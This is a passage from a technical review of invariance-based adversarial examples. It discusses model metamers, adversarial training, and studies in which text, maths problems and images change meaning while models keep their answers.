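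4. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the largest allowed step after every 3,000.

A mismatch of 0.1 means the difference between the two sets of activations is a tenth of the size of the original set. A match at one stage carries over to every later stage unless some connections bypass that stage, so Feather and colleagues used only stages where all the branches had joined again.

The search never makes the match exact, so a metamer had to meet two conditions to be kept. Its activations had to be closer to the original's than chance would explain, judged against a million random pairs of training examples on three measures of similarity. The network also had to assign it the same class as the original. The first condition is lenient, since two sets of activations can be far more alike than those of random pairs and still differ noticeably. In practice, the correlations were generally close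 to 1, and differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

The search for model metamers does not favour images that look wrong to people. By contrast, the search on an ordinary ResNet-152 in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* started from a picture of a different object, so it was likely to produce a picture of the wrong object.

### Recognition falls with depth

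The image experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. People got about 89% of natural images right in the same task in laboratory tests for an earlier conference paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so recognising an easy version could not help with a hard one.

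In the speech experiments, participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Most experiments had about 20 participants, and the study tested 270 people on images and 120 on sounds.

Feather and colleagues first tested five standard object-recognition networks, then five more trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, although the networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the original photographs. People's recognition of metamers from the two speech networks declined in the same way. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise because they were nearly copies of the originals, while many from late stages looked or sounded like noise.

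Learning from labels does not seem to be the cause. Four networks trained without labels, by learning to give similar activations to different views of one image, produced late-stage metamers that were about as hard to recognise as those from networks trained with labels. Two networks trained on repainted photographs, which make texture less useful for telling classes apart, did no better than ordinary networks.

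### When people see no object at all

A wrong answer in a forced choice can mean that someone sees a different object, or that they see no object and are guessing. Wrong answers for metamers from late stages had no reliable pattern, which suggests guessing. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues would therefore label most of these metamers ⊥, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples under the 2020 definition. They are also much too far from the original photographs to lie within any usual radius.

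Model metamers show more about a network than random static that a digit classifier labels 3. A "none of these" option could fix the error on static if the network's activations for static differ from those for digits. But a metamer of a bear produces nearly the same activations at a given layer as a particular photograph of a bear, so any classifier that uses only that layer will have difficulty accepting the photograph and rejecting the noise-like metamer, whatever options it has.

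It is less clear whether this is a fault of invariance. A photograph always matches its own activations, but the search starts from noise and returns whichever match it can reach. If the network is very sensitive, a small change to the noise may be enough to produce a match, so the result could reflect sensitivity rather than invariance. The same ambiguity arose when a search gave one photograph the logits of another.

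The search method also affects whether people recognise a metamer. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search, people recognised more of the metamers of a standard AlexNet, an older image classifier, though still far fewer than natural images. The basic result still holds, because if a network ignored only what people ignore, every metamer would be recognisable, however the search found it. Comparisons between networks are less certain, because the search may be more likely to find unrecognisable metamers in some networks than in others.

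Success in the test is also weak evidence. A network that passed its input through unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers, as Feather and colleagues point out, but it would not have learned to recognise anything.

### Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks. People recognised each network's metamers significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and the preference for smooth images did not raise recognition as much as adversarial training did. However, people still recognised late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks less often than natural images.

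Adversarial training also helped speech networks in most cases. It helped more when the attack altered the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear, than when it altered the sound wave.

This agrees with the earlier finding by Engstrom and colleagues that, in robust networks, an image took on a target's features only after it came to resemble the target. Feather and colleagues also measured what people recognise, and tested many stages instead of only the layer before the logits.

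However, more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, a moderate relationship remains possible.

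A comparison of two modified AlexNets, LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet, is more informative. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust to ordinary attacks and to feature adversaries, the altered photographs that Sabour and colleagues introduced. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly when the metamers came from intermediate stages.

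Lower sensitivity is therefore unlikely to be the only reason some networks have better metamers. The comparison does not completely rule out that possibility, because ordinary attacks and feature adversaries measure sensitivity around photographs, while the search for a metamer starts from noise.

### Invariances that networks do not share

If a network ignores certain features because its task requires it to, other networks trained for the same task should ignore them too. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the other networks. Most could not recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. They were better at recognising the metamers of adversarially trained networks, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances specific to a single network.

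Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people largely recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Researchers could therefore use other networks to screen new models for unrecognisable metamers before recruiting participants.

People might also have private invariances, in which case the metamers would show a general property of recognition rather than a difference between people and networks. Nobody can currently run the same search on a brain, because it requires access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture substantially reduced networks' private invariances, so a recognition system need not have them. This is a good argument that private invariances are avoidable, but it does not show that people lack them. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to guide a search for metamers, may be a more direct way to study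 the question.

If adversarial training removes private invariances, robust networks might end up alike. Jones and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that adversarially robust networks learn similar internal representations whatever their architecture. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich compared networks trained at ℓ2 radii from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. They also made metamers at the layer before the logits, but started each search from a photograph of another class instead of noise.

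Pairs of more robust networks gave the same label more often on these metamers but less often on ordinary photographs. On full ImageNet, the networks' representations became more similar as robustness increased, according to four measures, but this trend was not consistent on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The growing agreement on metamers need not mean that robust networks share more invariances. The metamers of standard networks looked almost exactly like their starting photographs. The network a metamer was made for gives it the target's class, but a second network would probably label it by what it shows, so the two disagree. The metamers of robust networks contained visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish, which a second network could also use. Part of the growing agreement may therefore come from robust networks losing sensitivities that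 other networks don't share. Klabunde and colleagues did not test people, so the networks could also agree on an answer that people would reject.

To find where the disagreement on ordinary photographs came from, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each of their most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one. The new classifiers were less accurate and less robust than the originals, but they generally agreed with one another more often than either the originals or standard networks did. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises in the final layer, where the networks turn similar features into decisions.

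### Searching as far from the original as possible

A metamer search stops when it finds a match, which may be close to the original in the ways that matter to people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* instead moves an image's representation as far as possible from a reference while nearly preserving the activation of one later unit, such as the one that scores "cup".

The search needs no gradients. A generative network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images, and the program tries 50 lists in each round. It records how far each image is from the reference and how much the unit's activation has changed. An image at a distance of 200 that changes the activation by 10% initially ranks equally with one at 250 that changes it by 20%, because each is better on one measure. An image at 180 that changes it by 30% ranks below both. The program breaks ties in favour of the smaller change in activation,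 then uses the best 30% of the lists to choose the next 50, for up to 500 rounds.

Moving the image in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast. Moving its representation at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and moving it at a late layer changed the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object. Twenty-five people saw the images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 more often than images from a standard one, but the gap was smaller for deeper layers. For the robust network, people recognised images most often when the search moved the pixels and least often when it moved the late layer. For the standard network, the late-layer images were the easiest to recognise.

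The paper also showed these images, and metamers made from the same photographs, to six standard and six ℓ2-robust networks. Each cell gives the accuracy of the standard networks first and the robust ones second:

| Source network and stage | Metamers | Images moved as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99.9% / 98.9% | 39.7% / 22.4% |
| Standard, middle layer | 93.9% / 88.3% | 47.6% / 25.6% |
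| Standard, late layer | 31.0% / 12.1% | 77.9% / 63.6% |
| ℓ2-robust, pixels | 99.8% / 98.9% | 84.3% / 93.6% |
| ℓ2-robust, middle layer | 99.7% / 98.5% | 72.2% / 85.7% |
| ℓ2-robust, late layer | 99.4% / 99.0% | 72.1% / 88.8% |

For the standard network's late layer, the two methods give opposite impressions. The generative network may explain some of the difference, because it had learned to produce natural-looking pictures, which kept the search away from noise. The metamers in this comparison also matched their originals poorly. At this layer they were on average 357 units from their originals, hardly closer than two different photographs of the same category (385). In the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The low scores of 31.0% and 12.1% could therefore reflect an unsuccessful search as much as the network's invariances. Feather and colleagues excluded failed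 matches, so their results are better evidence for the decline with depth.

The images that the search moved as far as possible are not necessarily invariance-based examples either, because the search does not keep the model's whole decision constant. In one test of the robust network that used synthetic reference images, even the chosen unit's activation fell by an average of 34%.

An ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50, trained at a radius of 4/255, gave a different pattern. Other ℓ∞-robust networks recognised its images about equally well at every depth, or better at the later stages. The paper concludes that ℓ∞ training produces more interpretable invariances than ℓ2 training. However, no people saw these images, and standard networks recognised them less well. Networks trained the same way may share an invariance that people do not have. In the ℓ2 experiment, the robust networks' scores followed people's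 closely, so the conclusion is plausible for people but not established.

### Why recognisable metamers do not contradict the digit results

More robust networks agreed less often with people about MNIST digits whose meaning had changed, but in the metamer experiments robust networks were closer to people. The same network can show both results, because the digit test requires only the final decision to stay the same, while a metamer must reproduce all the activations at a chosen stage.

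Suppose an input consists of two numbers, u and v, and a layer passes both on unchanged. The only metamer of an input at this layer is the input itself, so people recognise every metamer. But if the network classifies by the sign of u and people classify by the sign of v, changing v from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the correct label but not the network's decision. The layer passes the metamer test, yet the network still has an invariance-based adversarial example within a radius of 0.2.

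The two tests also choose their images differently. Feather and colleagues start from noise, set no limit on distance and accept whatever match the search reaches. Tramèr and colleagues start from a digit and make a small change to give it another meaning. A network can therefore fail on a few well-chosen changes of this kind even if searches from noise nearly always produce a recognisable picture.

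The training radius also matters. The robust ResNet-50 in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* was trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, which probably includes few changes of meaning, unlike a radius of 0.4 on MNIST. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of 19. Training at a radius of 3 could still do some harm, since even small radii reduced agreement with people on MNIST. Measuring that harm would require testing robust ImageNet networks on many photographs like the one with the pineapple.

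The walk from a goose to a terrier is evidence that the two properties occur together. Balasubramanian and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network that tends to have recognisable metamers, and it stayed confident in the goose class as the picture changed into a terrier. Their walk had to keep only that confidence nearly constant, whereas a metamer at the layer before the logits has to match 2,048 activations.

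## Text whose meaning changes while the model's answer stays the same

Researchers who study text replace the pixel norm with a set of permitted edits, such as deleting a word or swapping it for another, and often limit how many an attacker may make. The number of edits is no better a guide to meaning than pixel distance, because a single word such as "not" can reverse what a sentence means. Changing "The firm hired her" to "The firm fired her" takes one swap and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "The company employed her" takes two and keeps nearly the same meaning.

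A program can use a dictionary of opposites or a list of names to make text edits that usually change the correct answer, so experiments on text can cover far more examples than the few dozen altered digit images. But in most of these experiments nobody checks each new answer, and some edits leave the correct answer unchanged.

### Deleting words until a question means nothing

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened the inputs of models for three tasks. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral), given another sentence, the premise. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture.

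Their method, input reduction, scores the importance of each word xᵢ as

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the model's answer y, and x₋ᵢ is the input without that word. The program deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and continues for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It shortens only the question or the hypothesis and leaves the paragraph, premise or picture alone.

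One SQuAD paragraph says that the inventor Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. After the program reduced the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence. On average, the questions in SQuAD and VQA shrank to 2.3 words and the hypotheses in SNLI to 1.5.

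Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and showed the full text to one group of people and the shortened text to another. The model's answers to the shortened versions were all still "correct", but people's scores fell:

| Task | People, full text | People, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, which gives credit for partly correct phrases) | 80.6% | 31.7% |
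| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The shortened question, "did", has no correct answer, and the SQuAD model could not return "no answer". The question therefore belongs to the un-labelable class and is not an invariance-based adversarial example under the 2020 definition.

The SNLI results are less clear. People still gave 60.6% of the shortened contradictions their original label, which means many of the fragments kept some of their meaning. Other fragments may have gained a different valid label. In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the program reduced the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still answered "contradiction" with 71% confidence, although the premise makes "dancing" true if it counts as a statement.

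In another example, a paragraph names the places where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The program first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence barely changed. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would instead change the correct answer, and if the model kept its old answer, the new question would meet the formal definition of an invariance-based adversarial example. Feng and colleagues did not try such replacements.

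They fine-tuned the models to be as uncertain as possible on shortened inputs, which did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Afterwards, the program could shorten SQuAD questions only to 5.0 words on average, and people's score on the shortened questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning on inputs with randomly deleted words did not have this effect.

### Changing a question and keeping its answer

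Two years later, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for altered questions that people can still read. Undersensitivity is their term for a model's failure to respond to a meaningful change. Their program replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one country with another, or a word with another of the same part of speech.

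They attacked BERT, then a widely used language model, after training it on SQuAD2.0. Some questions in this dataset can't be answered from the paragraph provided, and the correct output for those is "NoAnswer". In one case, the paragraph says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability.

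An attack succeeds only if the old answer becomes more probable than before, which is stricter than the definition requires. The search works as follows:

1. Try up to η random replacements for a name or word in the question.
2. Keep the five versions that give the old answer the highest probability.
3. Stop if one of them exceeds the original probability. Otherwise make another replacement in each version, up to ρ times.

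With η = 256 and ρ = 6, the program can query the model up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times per question. With this limit, swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had answered, and swapping other words succeeded on up to 95%.

Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks and found that 84% of the name swaps, but only 51% of the word swaps, produced a well-formed question with a different correct answer. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense ("Who built the monks?") or still had the old answer. If these shares hold in general, each method found a valid attack on a little under half of the questions, even though their raw success rates differed widely.

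The valid questions have a correct label even when the paragraph doesn't answer them, because the model can output "NoAnswer". In the original SQuAD, which lacks this option, a small search succeeded on 70% of questions, compared with 34% in SQuAD2.0. Welbl and colleagues find the 70% hard to interpret because the model had no correct output to give.

The formal definition also requires the model to answer the original question correctly. BERT's answers exactly matched the reference for only 56.4% of the questions the program attacked successfully. Multiplying the three figures for name swaps (54.7%, 84% and 56.4%) gives an estimate that about 26% of the questions yielded an example meeting every condition. This estimate assumes that validity and correctness are independent, and it counts right answers as wrong if their wording differs slightly from the reference.

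Questions on which the attack failed had started with a higher average probability than those on which it succeeded (83.8% against 72.9%). Confident answers may be more dependable, but the success criterion also contributes to this difference. The search has to find a higher probability than the original, which is harder when the answer starts at 99%.

Welbl and colleagues also trained BERT on changed questions labelled "NoAnswer". Training on randomly changed questions lowered the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%, and training on questions found by the search lowered it to 28.3%. The random changes also raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 76.0% to 80.7% but lowered it on answerable ones from 70.1% to 66.1%, so part of the protection may come from the model answering "NoAnswer" more often.

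A separate test suggests that such training can also make a model use more of the question. A smaller BERT had learned from paragraphs that contained only one number, so it could answer a "how many" question by returning that number without using the rest of the question. On paragraphs with several numbers, training on changed questions raised its F1 score from 48.0% to 58.9%.

### Fickleness and obstinacy

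Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, study both failures together, calling a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the correct one changes. They define an obstinate adversarial example in the same way as a bounded invariance-based example, except that a set of permitted sentences replaces the ball. They do not explicitly exclude inputs that cannot be labelled, but swapping one word for its opposite usually leaves a readable sentence.

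They used two tasks in which a model compares a pair of sentences. MNLI has the same three labels as SNLI, and QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. To test fickleness, a program could replace any number of words with near-synonyms. To test obstinacy, it could replace one word with an antonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. For example, it changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of two duplicate questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems, and BERT still classified them as duplicates.

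Chen and colleagues then trained models with SAFER, a certified defence that replaces words with random synonyms during training. For BERT on MNLI, the attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 10.6% for synonym attacks but rose from 57.5% to 63.3% for antonym attacks. For RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Both models also became more obstinate on QQP.

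This resembles the trade-off in image models, but the certified digit classifier has to make such errors and these models don't. The synonyms and antonyms are on separate lists, so a model could in principle keep its answer after every synonym swap and change it after every antonym swap. These models are more like the digit networks that came to agree less with people at radii too small to contain a change of meaning.

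Bad synonyms could still cause some of the harm directly. The program treats two words as synonyms if their word vectors, which reflect the contexts the words appear in, are close enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps can change a sentence's meaning, as when "race" in "the human race" is treated as a competition. Training a model on these changed sentences with their old labels teaches it to ignore real changes in meaning.

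The antonym scores have a similar weakness, because nobody relabelled the sentences. If a premise says that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether it entails "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the score counts it as obstinate. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues attacked only entailments, contradictions and duplicate questions. Even so, part of the increase after SAFER training could come from models that stopped wrongly changing their answers to such sentences.

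The result also depends on the defence and the kind of edit. A2T, which searches for synonym attacks during training, made BERT slightly less obstinate on MNLI and much less obstinate on QQP, but it made RoBERTa slightly more obstinate on both. When the program added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER increased obstinacy on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. The evidence for a trade-off in text therefore comes mainly from tests of SAFER with antonym swaps.

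### Balanced Adversarial Training

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar inputs close together in its internal representation and dissimilar ones far apart. For each training sentence x, a program makes a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o. Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) then adds a second term to the usual classification loss, in one of two forms:

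- BAT-Pairwise: α d(x, x_f) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_o))
- BAT-Triplet: λ max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, m is a margin, and α, β and λ are weights. If the synonym version is at distance 0.2, the antonym version is at 0.3, and the margin is 1, the triplet term is λ(0.2 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.9λ. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.9, the term falls to 0.2λ.

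With a margin of 1, neither maximum has an effect, because no distance exceeds 1. The triplet form is then the pairwise form with equal weights, so the choice between them matters less than it appears from the formulas. Chen and colleagues found that margins close to 1 worked best.

The results for BERT, as the percentage of attacks that succeeded, were:

| Training | MNLI, antonyms | MNLI, synonyms | QQP, antonyms | QQP, synonyms |
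|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.5% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| A2T | 56.5% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 14.7% |
| SAFER | 63.3% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| BAT-Pairwise | 35.5% | 26.7% | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| BAT-Triplet | 34.3% | 25.7% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

Both forms of BAT defend against both attacks better than normal training does, and accuracy on unaltered sentences hardly changes. But they defend against synonym attacks less well than SAFER. On MNLI, these attacks succeed more than twice as often against BAT-Triplet as against SAFER.

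Training and testing both used WordNet antonyms, so a model could improve on the test by learning to respond to antonyms without getting better at detecting other changes of meaning. The negation test could have shown whether the benefit extends beyond antonyms, but Chen and colleagues report its results only for SAFER.

### Mathematics problems with a new answer

A well-known problem may have appeared many times in a large language model's training data, so the model can also repeat the old answer because it has memorized it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. Both edits change the correct answer, but the original method of solution still works after the simple edit and fails after the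 hard one.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edits are good evidence that o1-mini was not just reciting old answers. A model doing that would have scored zero on them, but o1-mini scored as well as it did on the originals. The lower scores on the hard edits do not measure memorisation, because the students made those problems harder on purpose.

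Huang and colleagues therefore counted how often a wrong answer to a hard edit was the correct answer to the original problem. For 15 of the 18 models, such answers made up less than 10% of the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 171 errors, so at most 17 of its 279 answers could have repeated the original answer. The three exceptions, which included o1-mini, were among the strongest models. They made fewer other mistakes, so repetition accounted for a larger share of their errors.

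One problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In those cases, the edited problem meets the formal definition of an invariance-based adversarial example.

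Memorising a problem can also mislead a model without making it repeat the original answer. Another original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and its edited version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. In five of 20 trials, o1-mini returned both 10 and 13 instead of just 10. It answered as if the problem still asked for all the integers, but its answer differed from the original answer of 5, so this is not an invariance-based example. Judging by the reasoning in 20 errors from each model, Huang and colleagues attributed eight of o1-mini's errors and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation in this broader sense.

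The definition assumes that a model gives one output per input, but in these trials the answers varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 3 of its 10 failures came from using the original condition. For a model that samples its answers, reporting how often it repeats the old answer makes more sense than reporting whether it does.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) connects such errors to memory more directly. It pairs well-known riddles with altered versions that still look like riddles but need only a literal answer. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). If a model had an even chance on both versions, one step up on the study's measure of memorisation would change its chances to about 59% on the original and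 43% on the altered version. This is a correlation, but it could not easily be explained by a general lack of ability, which would lower both scores.

### Pictures that contradict a familiar fact

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make similar mistakes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, board games and optical illusions. After people reviewed the edited pictures and rejected debatable ones, the team asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the altered parts or judge the altered illusion.

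All five models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the edited images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers fit the familiar version instead. The 17% also includes unaltered illusions. Without those, accuracy would be about 13%, which leaves roughly one answer in ten that was wrong in some other way. On animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

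A model that recognises a puma can answer "four legs" from memory, so the perfect scores on unaltered subjects do not show that the models can count. Masking the background of the edited images is a better test because it removes cues to the familiar answer. Masking raised accuracy to 38% and reduced the share of familiar answers to 35%. But the share of other wrong answers rose to about a quarter, so the models often miscounted once they stopped giving the remembered number.

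Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it counted legs with 95% accuracy. As with the nuisance variables of the fi-RevNet, the information was present but did not determine the answer. This test requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT-4.1.

One task used a newly invented grid, so the models had no memorised fact about it. They had to count the shapes in a cell that broke the pattern of its neighbours. They were right 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers followed the pattern. Expectations formed from the rest of an image can therefore cause the same kind of error as memory, and a wrong answer that matches an expectation doesn't show which of the two caused it.

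The correct answer must also be clear to people. *CounterCount* (2026), a benchmark whose images conflict with what models know about familiar objects, criticises a similar benchmark for including ambiguous images. If people cannot agree on how many legs a picture shows, a model that gives the usual number has not clearly made an error.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports newer models and separates errors that follow prior expectations from all others. These are its results for GPT-5:

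| Type of question | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images | Expected but wrong | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 2.3% |

An "expected but wrong" answer meets the formal definition only if the model was right about the original image. If each edited image has one original, and the expected answer is the correct one for that original, the table gives a minimum for how often the model was right about the original and repeated that answer for the edited image. For counting, the minimum is 93.2 + 84.5 − 100, or about 78% of the pairs. For medical images it is 27%, and for industrial images the calculation gives no minimum. GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 66.3% of the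 edited medical images but was right about only 60.8% of the originals, so in some of those cases it must have been wrong about the original too.

Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better at counting, answering 19.5% of the questions correctly and giving the expected but wrong answer to 73.7%. It was right about 84.1% of the originals, so in at least about 58% of cases it got the original right and then gave the expected but wrong answer to the altered version. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may make fewer of these errors.

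## Training methods aimed at excessive invariance

Balanced Adversarial Training teaches a language model to respond to antonyms, which a program can look up in a dictionary. No such dictionary exists for images, so researchers needed other ways to make image classifiers respond to changes in meaning. One team changed the training loss, another added harmless rotations and shifts to the training images, and a third trained on altered digits that people had relabelled. All three tested their methods on handwritten digits.

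### Why cross-entropy leaves evidence unused

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose every training image shows a digit and has one white pixel on its left edge, whose position reveals the digit. A network that uses only this pixel can reach p = 0.999, a loss of about 0.001. Learning the digit's shape as well could reduce the loss by at most that amount, so training does almost nothing to make the network use the shape.

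*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* puts this argument in terms of mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. If ten digits are equally common, a feature that always identifies the digit has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information about the label, while an irrelevant feature has none.

The analysis uses the paper's invertible network, which turns an image x into logits, z_s, and nuisance variables, z_n, that play no part in the decision. Because the network discards nothing, z_s and z_n together contain all the information that the image has about its label, y. This total can be split in two ways:

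- I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)
- I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The term I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information about the label y that the nuisance variables z_n add when the logits z_s are already known, and I(y; z_s | z_n) is the information that the logits add when the nuisance variables are already known.

Ordinary training increases only I(y; z_s). In the example, it could put the pixel's position in the logits and leave the digit's shape in the nuisance variables. The logits would then contain all 3.32 bits of information about the label, so training could not increase I(y; z_s) any further. But the nuisance variables would also contain 3.32 bits, because the shape identifies the digit too. If someone erased the pixel, the logits would lose all their information about the label, even though the digit would still be easy to read.

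### A second classifier as an opponent

Jacobsen's team therefore proposed a loss that also reduces I(y; z_n), called independence cross-entropy. It adds a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables alone. For an image with label y, the loss is

L = −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y)

where p_s(y) is the probability that the logits give to the correct class, and p_n(y) is the probability that the nuisance classifier gives to it. Training adjusts the main network's weights, θ, to lower L and the nuisance classifier's weights, θ_nc, to raise it:

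min over θ, max over θ_nc, of L

Suppose the logits give the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the nuisance classifier gives it 0.9. Using natural logarithms, L is 0.01 − 0.11 = −0.10. If the main network changes its nuisance variables so that the nuisance classifier does no better than chance, p_n falls to 0.1 and L falls to 0.01 − 2.30 = −2.29. The main network can therefore lower its loss by removing evidence about the label from the variables it does not use for classification. Because the network is invertible, that evidence must move elsewhere, and the method is meant to move it into the logits.

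The method depends on a good nuisance classifier. The classifier's success gives a lower bound on I(y; z_n), which the main network reduces. A low bound does not prove that the information is gone, because a weak classifier may miss it. The bound is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones. Jacobsen's team recommends checking the result after training, for instance with a more powerful nuisance classifier. To make training more stable, the team also added a term that encourages the nuisance variables to follow a simple distribution independent of the logits.

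### What the theorem assumes about the shifted data

The paper includes a theorem about data that differs from the training data, such as digits whose revealing pixel someone has erased. Writing D for the training data and Adv for the shifted data, it makes three assumptions:

- I_D(y; z_n) = 0. Training has removed all information about the label from the nuisance variables.
- I_Adv(y; z_n) ≤ I_D(y; z_n). The shift does not give the nuisance variables any new information about the label.
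- I_Adv(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I_Adv(y; z_s). Knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative.

The last assumption rules out labels that can be predicted only from the two parts together. Suppose z_s and z_n are each a random 0 or 1, and the label is "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. Knowing just one of the numbers doesn't help predict the label, even though the two together determine it.

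The proof is short. The first two assumptions imply that I_Adv(y; z_n) = 0, so all the label information in the shifted images is in I_Adv(y; z_s | z_n). By the third assumption, this is no larger than I_Adv(y; z_s). The logits cannot contain more information about the label than the image they come from, so

I_Adv(y; z_s) = I_Adv(y; x)

In other words, the logits contain all the label information in the shifted images. The theorem as printed has I_D(y; x) on the right instead, which would mean that the logits contain all the label information in the original training images. That does not follow from the assumptions. If the shift turned every image black, all three assumptions could hold, but no network could recover the labels. The two versions agree when the shift leaves enough evidence to identify every digit, as it does when it erases the pixel.

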